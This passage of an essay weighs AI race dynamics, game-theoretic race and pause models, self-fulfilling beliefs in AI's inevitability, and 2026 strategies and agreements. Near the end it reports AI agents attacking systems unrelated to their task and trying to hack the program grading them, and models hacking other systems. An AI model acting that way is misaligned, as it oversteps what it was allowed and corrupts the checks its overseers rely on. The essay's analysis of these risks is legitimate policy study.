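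Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that hiring a replacement can create a vacancy elsewhere. If an engineer resigns from an AI company and the company hires someone from a rival, the rival then has a job to fill, and so on along a chain. The effect of the resignation depends on the whole chain. If it ends with a new graduate who learns the job quickly, the field has lost little. But if no outsider can do the work, as may be the case with training frontier models, the chain ends with an unfilled job at one of the companies, and the resignation has slowed the field slightly.

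### One researcher, one company, every capable state

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander describes SURA as the view that, even if others carry on, employees should resign, companies should stop and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Alexander opposes all of this but supports a pause that everyone joins.

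The replaceability argument can be true of a single employee or company but false of all the capable countries together. Suppose four companies, two in each of two countries, are all about three years from building a dangerous system, and nobody else is close.

| Who stops | Who carries on | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | The same company | A replacement starts within months |
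| One company | Three competitors | They hire its staff and win its customers |
| One country | Two companies abroad | They build the system in about three years |
| Both countries | Nobody, for now | Nobody builds it while both bans hold |

Each company can truthfully say that if it stops, somebody else will build the system. That does not mean somebody will build it if all the companies stop. The same is true of inventors who work independently on the same problem.

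An engineer may also be hard to replace at a company that is itself easy to replace. If only one engineer at a company knows how to keep a large training run stable, that engineer could set the company back a year by leaving. But competitors could still finish on time, so the departure would have almost no effect on when the world gets the technology.

Even if both countries can stop the work together, a single researcher may be unable to bring about such a ban. But the example suggests that if a replacement will do the researcher's work anyway, resigning is valuable mainly if it makes a wider halt more likely. Explaining the resignation publicly or taking a job in government might help with that, but leaving quietly to work at a bank would not.

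If costs later fall far enough for other countries to build the system, the replaceability argument will become true of these two as well, and any agreement will have to include those other countries.

### Why belief about the danger matters

Whether two rivals can stop together depends on what each would do if it knew the other was going to stop. Suppose East and West each value their present situation at 50. If one builds superintelligence alone and it is safe, the builder gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both build it and it is safe, each gets 60. If it is not safe, everyone dies and both get 0. For simplicity, the risk is the same whether one side builds it or both do.

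With a 30% risk of disaster, the average results are as follows. West's is the first number in each pair.

| | East abstains | East builds |
|---|---|---|
| **West abstains** | 50, 50 | 14, 70 |
| **West builds** | 70, 14 | 42, 42 |

West does better by building whether East abstains (70 rather than 50) or builds (42 rather than 14). East is in the same position, so both build and get 42 each, although each would have got 50 if both had abstained. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Neither side will keep a promise to stop unless something changes the payoffs, such as penalties for cheating.

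With a 60% risk, the table changes.

| | East abstains | East builds |
|---|---|---|
| **West abstains** | 50, 50 | 8, 40 |
| **West builds** | 40, 8 | 24, 24 |

West now prefers to abstain if East does, because 50 is more than 40, but still prefers to build if East builds. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both sides can abstain without any penalties, as long as each trusts the other enough. In this example, West should abstain if it thinks East is more than about 62% likely to abstain. If the risk of disaster were 80%, a 21% chance would be enough.

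On these figures, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is between about 17% and 50%, and a stag hunt if the risk is above 50%. Below 17% there is no dilemma, because both sides do better if both build than if both abstain. People who agree about politics may therefore disagree about whether countries can stop racing because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Each side acts on its own estimate of the risk. If West thinks the risk is 60% and East thinks it is 30%, East will build regardless of what West does. If West knows this, it will build too. The more optimistic side decides the result, even if it is mistaken. For this reason, Smith argues that people worried about AI need to make China "properly scared".

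The two tables assume that a second project adds no danger. If each project instead has an independent 70% chance of killing everyone, West should stay out even if East is certain to build. West's average result is 6 (30% of 20) if only East builds. If West builds too, the chance that both systems are safe is only 9%, and West's average result falls to 5.4. The argument that someone else will build it anyway is therefore a reason to join a race only if joining improves one's own prospects.

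Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, made an early case along these lines in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She objected that people were calling AI development an arms race without checking whether the incentives fitted. A country gains power over its rivals by winning an ordinary arms race, but it gains nothing by being the first to build a system that kills everybody. She also thought people should try persuading the other side before assuming it would never slow down.

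A company can pause conditionally instead of racing or stopping for ever. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows. If the others ignore it, the company loses part of its lead, a much smaller sacrifice than Alexander's critics of racing seem to demand. Irving admits that companies may find a conditional pause harder to accept than it looks. They would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

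A company gives up even less by promising to stop if everyone else stops, because the promise takes effect only when all have joined. In March 2026 protesters planned to gather outside the offices of AI companies to ask for such a promise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something similar in principle, while Anthropic had shown interest without making an explicit commitment. A company might reasonably refuse if it doubted the others would keep their word. It might also refuse because it thinks the risk is low enough for everyone to gain from building, but then competition is not its reason for continuing.

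### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.

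If the winner's AI is safe, the winning team gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − e. If there is a disaster, everybody gets 0. The paper calls e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ, which is then the most it can expect to get. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

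s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can maintain only 20% safety. If enmity is 0.5, it can maintain 40%, and if enmity is 0.2 or less, it can make its AI completely safe. If the teams are exactly level and there is any enmity, each cuts safety to zero to get ahead, and disaster is certain.

In the paper's model, more teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. When capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also raises the risk. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the risk with two teams falls to 50%, because they have less reason to cut safety almost to nothing, as they would if they knew they were nearly level.

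Some people inside the industry describe a similar pressure. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) uses the same pressure to argue against stopping alone. He argues that companies can take costly precautions only if they have a lead, so if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and everybody would take more risks.

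The model supports Decker's view of the value of a lead, but whether stopping does harm depends on which team stops. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is at its maximum. The leader chooses 30% safety. If the leader drops out, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and chooses 10%. If the second team drops out instead, the leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses 40%. So the leading company may be right that the world would be less safe without it, but its closest rival would be wrong to claim the same.

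The model cannot settle whether someone else will build the technology, because in it every team must enter the race and one of them always finishes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were studying how careful the winner would be, so they had no need to let the teams agree not to build. Citing the model as proof that a race will happen is therefore circular.

Amodei believes that a leading company can also change what its rivals want. In his essay of November 2026, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice. Once a few recruits have done so, he reports, other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. This is an example of the side effects Glover described, except that it comes from taking part instead of refusing. Amodei acknowledges that a company in the lead has more of this influence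 but also speeds up the field. He adds that a company that is not in the lead still has some influence, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

### Authoritarian rivals

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei applied the replaceability argument to whole countries. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". His two main reasons were that AI has enormous economic and military value and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He also thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.

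By September he wanted companies to slow down but not halt, and his plan included coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as that proved possible. He still held that not building the technology at all would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

His argument assumes that the outcome would be worse if an authoritarian state built the technology. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article shared on the EA Forum, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, while the threat to other countries depends on how aggressive it is. Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. The objection has some force, but a government that used AI to make its rule permanent would be a terrible outcome even if it never attacked anyone. A peaceful government might also become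 more aggressive once it had overwhelming power.

The premise also assumes that whoever builds the system can control it. Amodei thinks losing control is a real risk, but he rejects the argument from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. His fear of being second makes sense given that belief.

Borretti, by contrast, expects people to lose control. He responds to the claim that China will build superintelligence if the West doesn't by arguing that if people in the West can understand why it would be catastrophic, so can people in China. He adds that although the two political systems differ, human beings govern both, and neither government wants to destroy itself. He thinks the promised economic gains should tempt neither side, because people would not control or benefit from the resulting economy.

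The "someone else" is limited to the two countries and handful of companies at the frontier, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate and check than one among fifty countries. But two rivals are enough for a prisoner's dilemma, and the small number of companies doesn't give either country a reason to stop. That reason has to come from a shared belief that the danger is great.

Borretti probably assumes too quickly that China would share this belief. American companies, politicians and researchers have seen much the same evidence and still disagree about the danger, so two governments that distrust each other could easily disagree too. Each might also suspect that the other's warnings were a trick to slow it down. Amodei has shown that China would have strong reasons to continue if it thought the technology was controllable, but he has not shown that it will keep thinking so.

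### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies, in an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release.

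Bengio rejected both the claim that the United States must get ahead of China and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He argued that no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. Two weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that it faced a threat none of its members would choose. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reports that he also wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

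The usual reply is that less careful people would take the places of those who left. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon described a version of this belief at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that staff there understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, reproduces several analogies that Alexander uses to defend staying. Alexander wishes nobody used Twitter but continues to use it, because if good people left, bad people would dominate it. He also would not ask people to desert the Ukrainian army just because war is evil. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are raising an army to overthrow the Mexican government and another group raises its own army to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and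 then restore democracy. Pace thinks the government should stop both.

The analogies differ in whether the better side is itself dangerous. The honest person in Alexander's analogy does little harm by being on Twitter, while the well-meaning private army in Pace's could still destroy a democracy. Pace's analogy therefore fits if even a careful company would probably lose control of superintelligence, and Alexander's fits better if it probably would not. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%, according to Mowshowitz, and thinks a very good version of the plan in which careful companies build first would work at least 90% of the time. Pace's analogy also includes a government strong enough to stop both armies, but no such authority exists over the United States and China.

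The reply to Bengio is weaker for some employees than for others. If a company can easily find an equally careful safety researcher, it makes little difference whether the current one stays or leaves. If the company would have to hire someone worse, staying is more valuable. But then the researcher's work may also be helping the company build and release more capable models, and leaving would slow that down. Someone deciding whether to stay has to compare the two effects, which could be very different for someone who tests models for dangerous abilities than for someone who trains them.

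It also matters what people do after leaving, a question Glover raised about his weapons scientist. Benton left Anthropic to join Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which assesses AI companies' systems from outside. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He has an interest in recruiting for it, but its existence still weakens the reply, because safety researchers give up far less by resigning if they can do similar work elsewhere than if they have to leave the field.

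## Whether belief in inevitability helps bring the outcome about

Some people who fear advanced AI work on it anyway, because they expect others to build it if they stop. Their work then gives people at rival companies the same reason to continue. If enough people reason this way, advanced AI will arrive partly because they believed it was coming.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied repeated discoveries, described this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His main example was an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound but fails because a rumour that it is about to fail makes depositors rush to take out their money. Predictions can affect a war in this way, though not Halley's comet. When two countries each believe that fighting is inevitable, each may build up its weapons for defence, which the other sees as a threat, and these preparations help to start the war.

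A forecast about a technology could work like the rumour about the bank:

1. Someone forecasts that a technology will arrive by about 2035.
2. Investors who believe the forecast pay companies to build it, and engineers move into the field.
3. Rivals see the spending, conclude that the forecast is right and start projects of their own.
4. All this work produces the technology by about 2035.
5. People cite its arrival as proof that it was always coming.

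The same events can follow a self-fulfilling prophecy or an ordinary correct forecast. Biggs (2011) distinguishes them in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. The invented figures below show how much the answer can vary.

| Outcome | Chance if people expect it | Chance if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A technology that needs heavy investment | 80% | 10% |
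| A technology that many people would build anyway | 80% | 78% |
| A disaster that precautions can prevent | 5% | 40% |

When a technology needs heavy investment, a forecast that it has an 80% chance of being developed will be accurate if people believe it, and so will a forecast of 10%. A forecaster's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the forecasts had no effect on the outcome.

Biggs adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of the people involved must think that their belief reflects the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is only a convention, and they have no trouble switching sides in France. The depositors in Merton's story, by contrast, don't realise that they are ruining the bank themselves.

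### Missile guidance and Moore's law

Donald MacKenzie, one of the two sociologists who argued that people could uninvent the bomb, applied the idea to technology in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. The first American intercontinental missiles, around 1960, could be expected to land within a mile or two of their targets, and by the 1980s the best could land within about a hundred metres. MacKenzie found that people had worked hard to sustain this improvement, even though it looked natural. Guidance laboratories promised greater accuracy, and officers who wanted to hit military targets wrote those promises into the requirements for the next missile. Engineers kept improving accuracy partly because everyone involved expected it to improve.

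Airliners used similar instruments, but their navigation systems did not become steadily more accurate. Once the error fell to about a nautical mile per hour of flight, airlines mostly wanted equipment that was cheaper and more reliable. The comparison is good evidence that physics alone did not drive the improvement in missiles, but weaker evidence that belief did, because air forces had a use for the extra accuracy and airlines had little.

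Moore's law is a clearer case of a forecast that helped people keep to a schedule. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Chipmakers depend on suppliers of lenses, chemicals and machinery, who have to know years ahead what their customers will want. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published roadmaps with this information. A company that planned for slower progress could expect to lose to competitors that did not. Moore later called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

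By Biggs's definition it was closer to driving on the left, since the companies knew they were coordinating. It also worked only within physical limits. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade. Investors and customers had good reason to believe this, but the chips got too hot, and speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz for years.

People have since used Moore's law to argue that much else is inevitable. Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil treated the growth of computer chips as a template for technological progress in general, then extended the pattern back to the beginning of the universe. If chipmakers kept Moore's law going partly by planning around it, it is poor evidence for a law of history that would hold regardless of what people planned.

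### The language of a race

Rivals can also make a forecast come true by reacting to one another. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talking about AI as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Such talk makes countries feel insecure, encourages them to cut corners on safety, and makes cooperation harder to discuss.

For example, in 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, when it had only a handful. The United States then deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union responded by building more of its own. By the early 1970s it did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false belief was only one cause, since the Soviet leaders had other reasons to want more missiles, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962.

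*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such visions become hard to abandon because investors need returns and governments have promises to keep. Agreement among the four governments may not confirm the forecast, since they could be relying on one another's judgement, like depositors who join a queue because it is already long.

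### Senators and executives

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for the idea of inevitability in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the testimony into themes a few lines at a time, and one theme was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

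Leach's most important example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. In July 2023 he mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the three witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for such a pause. Blumenthal compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss any attempt to slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

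His words don't go that far. The lack of law enforcers in a gold rush is as much a reason to send some as to give up. About six weeks later, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced general-purpose models. He seems to have thought a pause unlikely and regulation possible.

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, his remark could still have helped to make itself true, because he was predicting what people like himself would do. Suppose 60 senators would vote for a pause if they thought it could pass, but each believes that only 30 would. Nobody introduces the bill, so everyone's pessimism looks justified.

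Leach's method can show that people used the language of inevitability, but not how often or whether it changed any decision. It also doesn't establish where the senators got the idea. Leach thinks they took it from the industry, but Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. Leach has better evidence that people dropped the qualifications from hopes about AI as they repeated them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

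Leach also finds it contradictory for companies to call AI unstoppable while warning that strict rules would hold it back. The two claims are consistent if the companies mean that somebody will build AI, but that American companies might lose their lead under strict rules. This is the replaceability argument, which needs evidence about what other developers would do.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how company leaders write about the future, using two essays from autumn 2024. In one of them, *The Intelligence Age*, Altman describes history as a series of ages and writes that the path to the next one is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett argues that the word "path" suggests a destination that exists whether or not anyone sets out for it, which makes the choices of a few companies look like the next stage of history. But Altman's sentence also includes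 human will, which people can withhold.

The other essay, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, fits less well. Barkett relies most on a passage about the spread of democracy, in which Amodei wrote that humanity was heading that way "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two essays can't show how their readers reacted, and does not argue that either man is wrong about AI.

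### Beliefs and excuses

A belief can accompany an action without causing it. Merton argued that white Americans gave black children worse schools because they believed the children were less intelligent, and then took the poor results as proof. Biggs doubts that the belief came first. It may have been an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have improved the schools.

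The same doubt applies to AI companies. If a founder builds AI because it might make a fortune, and talks about inevitability mainly to answer critics, then changing the founder's mind about inevitability would not change what the founder does. The belief probably does affect engineers who would rather nobody built AI but think that refusing is useless. Estimating how much belief contributes would require finding out how many people in the industry are of each kind.

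A belief can also start a project that continues after people stop holding the belief. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs joined because they feared that Germany would build one. By late 1944, the Allies had evidence that Germany was nowhere near succeeding. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everybody else stayed. By then the factories had been built, the Allies were still at war with Japan, and the scientists badly wanted to solve the problem of making a bomb.

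The bomb also shows that a forecast can be both true and influential. In 1939 physicists told President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Their warning led to the work that produced a bomb by 1945, but it would have been correct even if he had ignored it, because it depended on how uranium behaves. People's beliefs affected when the bomb arrived and who had it first. Forecasts of superintelligence could therefore be correct even if they attract investment.

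A forecast can be correct even if it benefits the person making it. Executives have reason to call the future inevitable, and campaigners who ask for donations have as much reason to say it is open.

### How people react to what seems certain

Belief in inevitability could also help an outcome along by weakening opposition to it. Psychologists have found that people sometimes come to like what they expect to happen. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people in and around San Francisco in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person read a supposed expert forecast, and the forecasts ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. Supporters of both parties, but not people without a party, tended to rate a candidate's victory as more desirable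 when they had read that it was likely, even if he was from the other party.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. They viewed a large increase more favorably when it seemed more likely, and a large cut less favorably when it seemed less likely. For small changes, likelihood made no difference to their views.

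The effects were modest. Kay and colleagues did not report standardised effect sizes, but those for the election survey can be roughly calculated from their published statistics. Setting aside variation due to other factors, the forecast explained about 4% of the differences in how people rated a Bush victory and 6% for Gore. Party explained about 40%. A forecast could make opponents dislike a candidate less, but it seldom led anyone to switch sides.

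A small chance of avoiding the outcome may have the opposite effect. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told some students that lower speed limits would definitely take effect in their cities, and others that the limits would take effect if officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who had not heard of any decision, those who thought the limits were certain liked them more, while those who knew about the vote liked them less. The experiment had only 76 students, but among frequent drivers the effects were substantial and almost equal (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). A second experiment, with 258 Americans and a ban on using phones while driving, had similar results. People resented the ban even when they read that the chance of officials rejecting it was quite small.

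The two papers are hard to reconcile. An 80% chance of higher fees was enough to make students more accepting of them, but a ban that was very likely to pass provoked a backlash. Perhaps people resist a coming ban more than a coming price increase. If the later result applies to AI, calling a future inevitable would have a very different effect from calling it 95% likely. People who think AI is certain to take over their work may accept it, while people who see even a slim chance of preventing this may fight harder.

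Acceptance seems to grow again once a change has happened. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin reported three field studies, whose samples Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* describes:

- Laurin surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles and 50 in the week after it. The later group viewed the ban more favourably.
- In Ontario, 127 smokers answered a follow-up survey just before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 just after. Those who answered afterwards now recalled having smoked less in those places than they had originally reported.
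- A group of 621 Americans gave their views of Donald Trump twice before his inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. Nearly twice as many became more favourable after he took office as became less so.

Views of Trump shifted even among people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin concluded that polls about a planned policy will overestimate how much opposition remains once it is in force. That would give companies a reason to release AI products quickly and let the public get used to them, and opponents a reason to act before the release.

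None of these experiments was about AI, which arrives through many product releases rather than on a single day like an inauguration. They also measured what people felt or remembered, not whether they voted, protested or invested differently. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that Japanese experiments published in 2026 failed to reproduce a related 2005 result by Kay and other colleagues on how people defend their society when they feel it is under threat.

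### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Merton called a prediction that makes itself false a *suicidal prophecy*. President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have been one, since it helped justify the efforts that limited their spread.

Warnings that prevent harm tend to look like false alarms. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked. Others thought the danger had been exaggerated, since countries that had done much less also had few problems. The repairs probably prevented failures in some computers and were unnecessary in others.

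A warning can be both effective and accurate if people respond in proportion to it. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody takes precautions, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads people to take precautions that remove one point. If experts predict 40%, people will remove the risk entirely, and the forecast will have been too high. If they predict 20%, people will cut the risk to 20%, and the forecast will be right.

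Many warnings about superintelligence are meant to prevent the outcome they predict. Oldenburg and Papyshev group the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, with those who treat the course of AI as predetermined. But the institute's prediction is conditional on AI development continuing, and it wants governments to build an "off switch" for that development, which would be pointless if nothing could change its course.

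Such a warning can still backfire, because saying that a technology could take over the world implies that it would be extremely powerful. Fisher and Severini argue that a belief in transformative AI pressures people to build it first. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by getting people interested in it and helping the AI company DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the mechanism is plausible, because some people took from the warnings mainly that the technology was possible rather than that it was dangerous.

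### Changing what everyone expects

When belief in an outcome helps cause it, calling the outcome inevitable amounts to describing a choice that many people are making together. Each of them may be right that they can't change the outcome alone. A depositor who knows the rumour about Merton's bank is false should probably still join the queue, because the bank will fail if the others keep withdrawing.

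Merton thought that such a circle breaks only when people give up the belief that started it, but he doubted that telling them the truth would be enough. His evidence came from American trade unions, many of which had excluded black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so some did break strikes. This almost stopped in the industries where unions changed their rules and began to admit black workers.

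Governments addressed bank runs with deposit insurance, which the United States introduced nationally in 1933. An insured depositor has little reason to withdraw money even if everybody else does. Sweden had a different problem in the 1960s, when its people drove on the left and its neighbours on the right. No driver could safely change sides alone, even knowing that the rule was only a convention. The government set the change for 3 September 1967, rebuilt junctions, moved road signs and made sure everyone knew the date. The whole country changed sides that morning because each driver expected the others to do the same.

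## How the distinction works in AI strategy

No government has the authority over AI worldwide that Sweden's had over its roads when it set one morning for all drivers to switch sides of the road. People trying to influence the course of AI also disagree about how much of that course they should try to change. Four strategies had serious support in late 2026.

| Strategy | Supporters | What they expect anyway | What they would halt | Where they draw the line |
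|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the race | The Trump administration | Some country will build superintelligence | Only work or releases that threaten national security | Between the United States and its rivals |
| Pace | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | AI will keep advancing | Any step that safety work has not caught up with | At certain speeds and milestones |
| Pause and negotiate | The AI Futures Project | China will catch up if the United States slows down alone for many years | AI research and development, as soon as possible | At AI that could threaten human survival |
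| Prohibit superintelligence | Signatories of an October 2025 statement, Andrea Miotti, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Very little | Work that leads towards superintelligence | Between superintelligence and other AI |

### Winning the race

President Trump expects somebody to build superintelligence and wants it to be the United States. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said on 29 September 2026, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative (GovCIO Media, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). The administration also set out to remove regulations that hold back American leadership (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence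 Innovation and Security*, 2026). At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation argued for rejecting global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

The main outcome this strategy leaves open is who gets there first, which matters much less if the winner cannot control what it builds.

The administration is less opposed to halts than its slogans imply. It asked AI companies to pause or confine their research into breaking encryption, and the National Security Agency reportedly rejected or pulled back some frontier models. Officials who want AI to advance as fast as possible are evidently willing to stop parts of it when a specific harm worries them.

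### The White House accord

On the day he spoke of winners and losers, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under this one-page agreement, each company promises four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
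- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promise controls to stop their models from hacking into other systems, as several models had done in the preceding months. The signatories leave open whether governments should later turn these promises into law.

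The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or agreed testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord also doesn't limit how capable a model may become, how much computing power a company may use or how fast it may work.

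The accord is therefore a nearly pure case of opposing an outcome without opposing the technological advance. The companies promise that their models will not break into other people's computers, but they can still make those models as capable as they like. The promise would be enough if the companies knew how to keep it, but the accord does not require them to wait until they do.

Outside checks may also be weaker than they sound. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by promising evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither company has fully provided it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

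### Amodei's position from April 2025 to November 2026

In April 2025, when Amodei compared AI to a bus that people could steer but not stop, he mainly wanted to speed up safety research. He described a race between AI models' growing ability and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside them. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei saw one way to slow down, which was for democracies to use part of their lead to make powerful AI safer if export controls on chips put them one or two years ahead of China.

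In January 2026, Dario Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, and that its creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He still thought that denying chips to authoritarian countries might make it possible to slow development slightly.

By 12 September Amodei was writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed putting independent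 evaluators inside each company, then coordinating within the democracies, and finally with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman said he agreed about the need for pacing. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

On 30 November Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlined in more detail a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed auditors, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier. Anthropic also decided on its own that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make future models more capable.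 It also postponed *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next flagship model.

Amodei thus went from considering a substantial slowdown untenable in January to considering it necessary in September. Competition between companies and countries had not eased in those eight months, but his view of the danger and of how useful extra time would be had changed. His earlier claim seems to have described what people were willing to do more than what they could do. He could fairly reply that his practical steps so far amount to weeks of delay, which is still only a slight moderation.

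### Whether pacing is a halt

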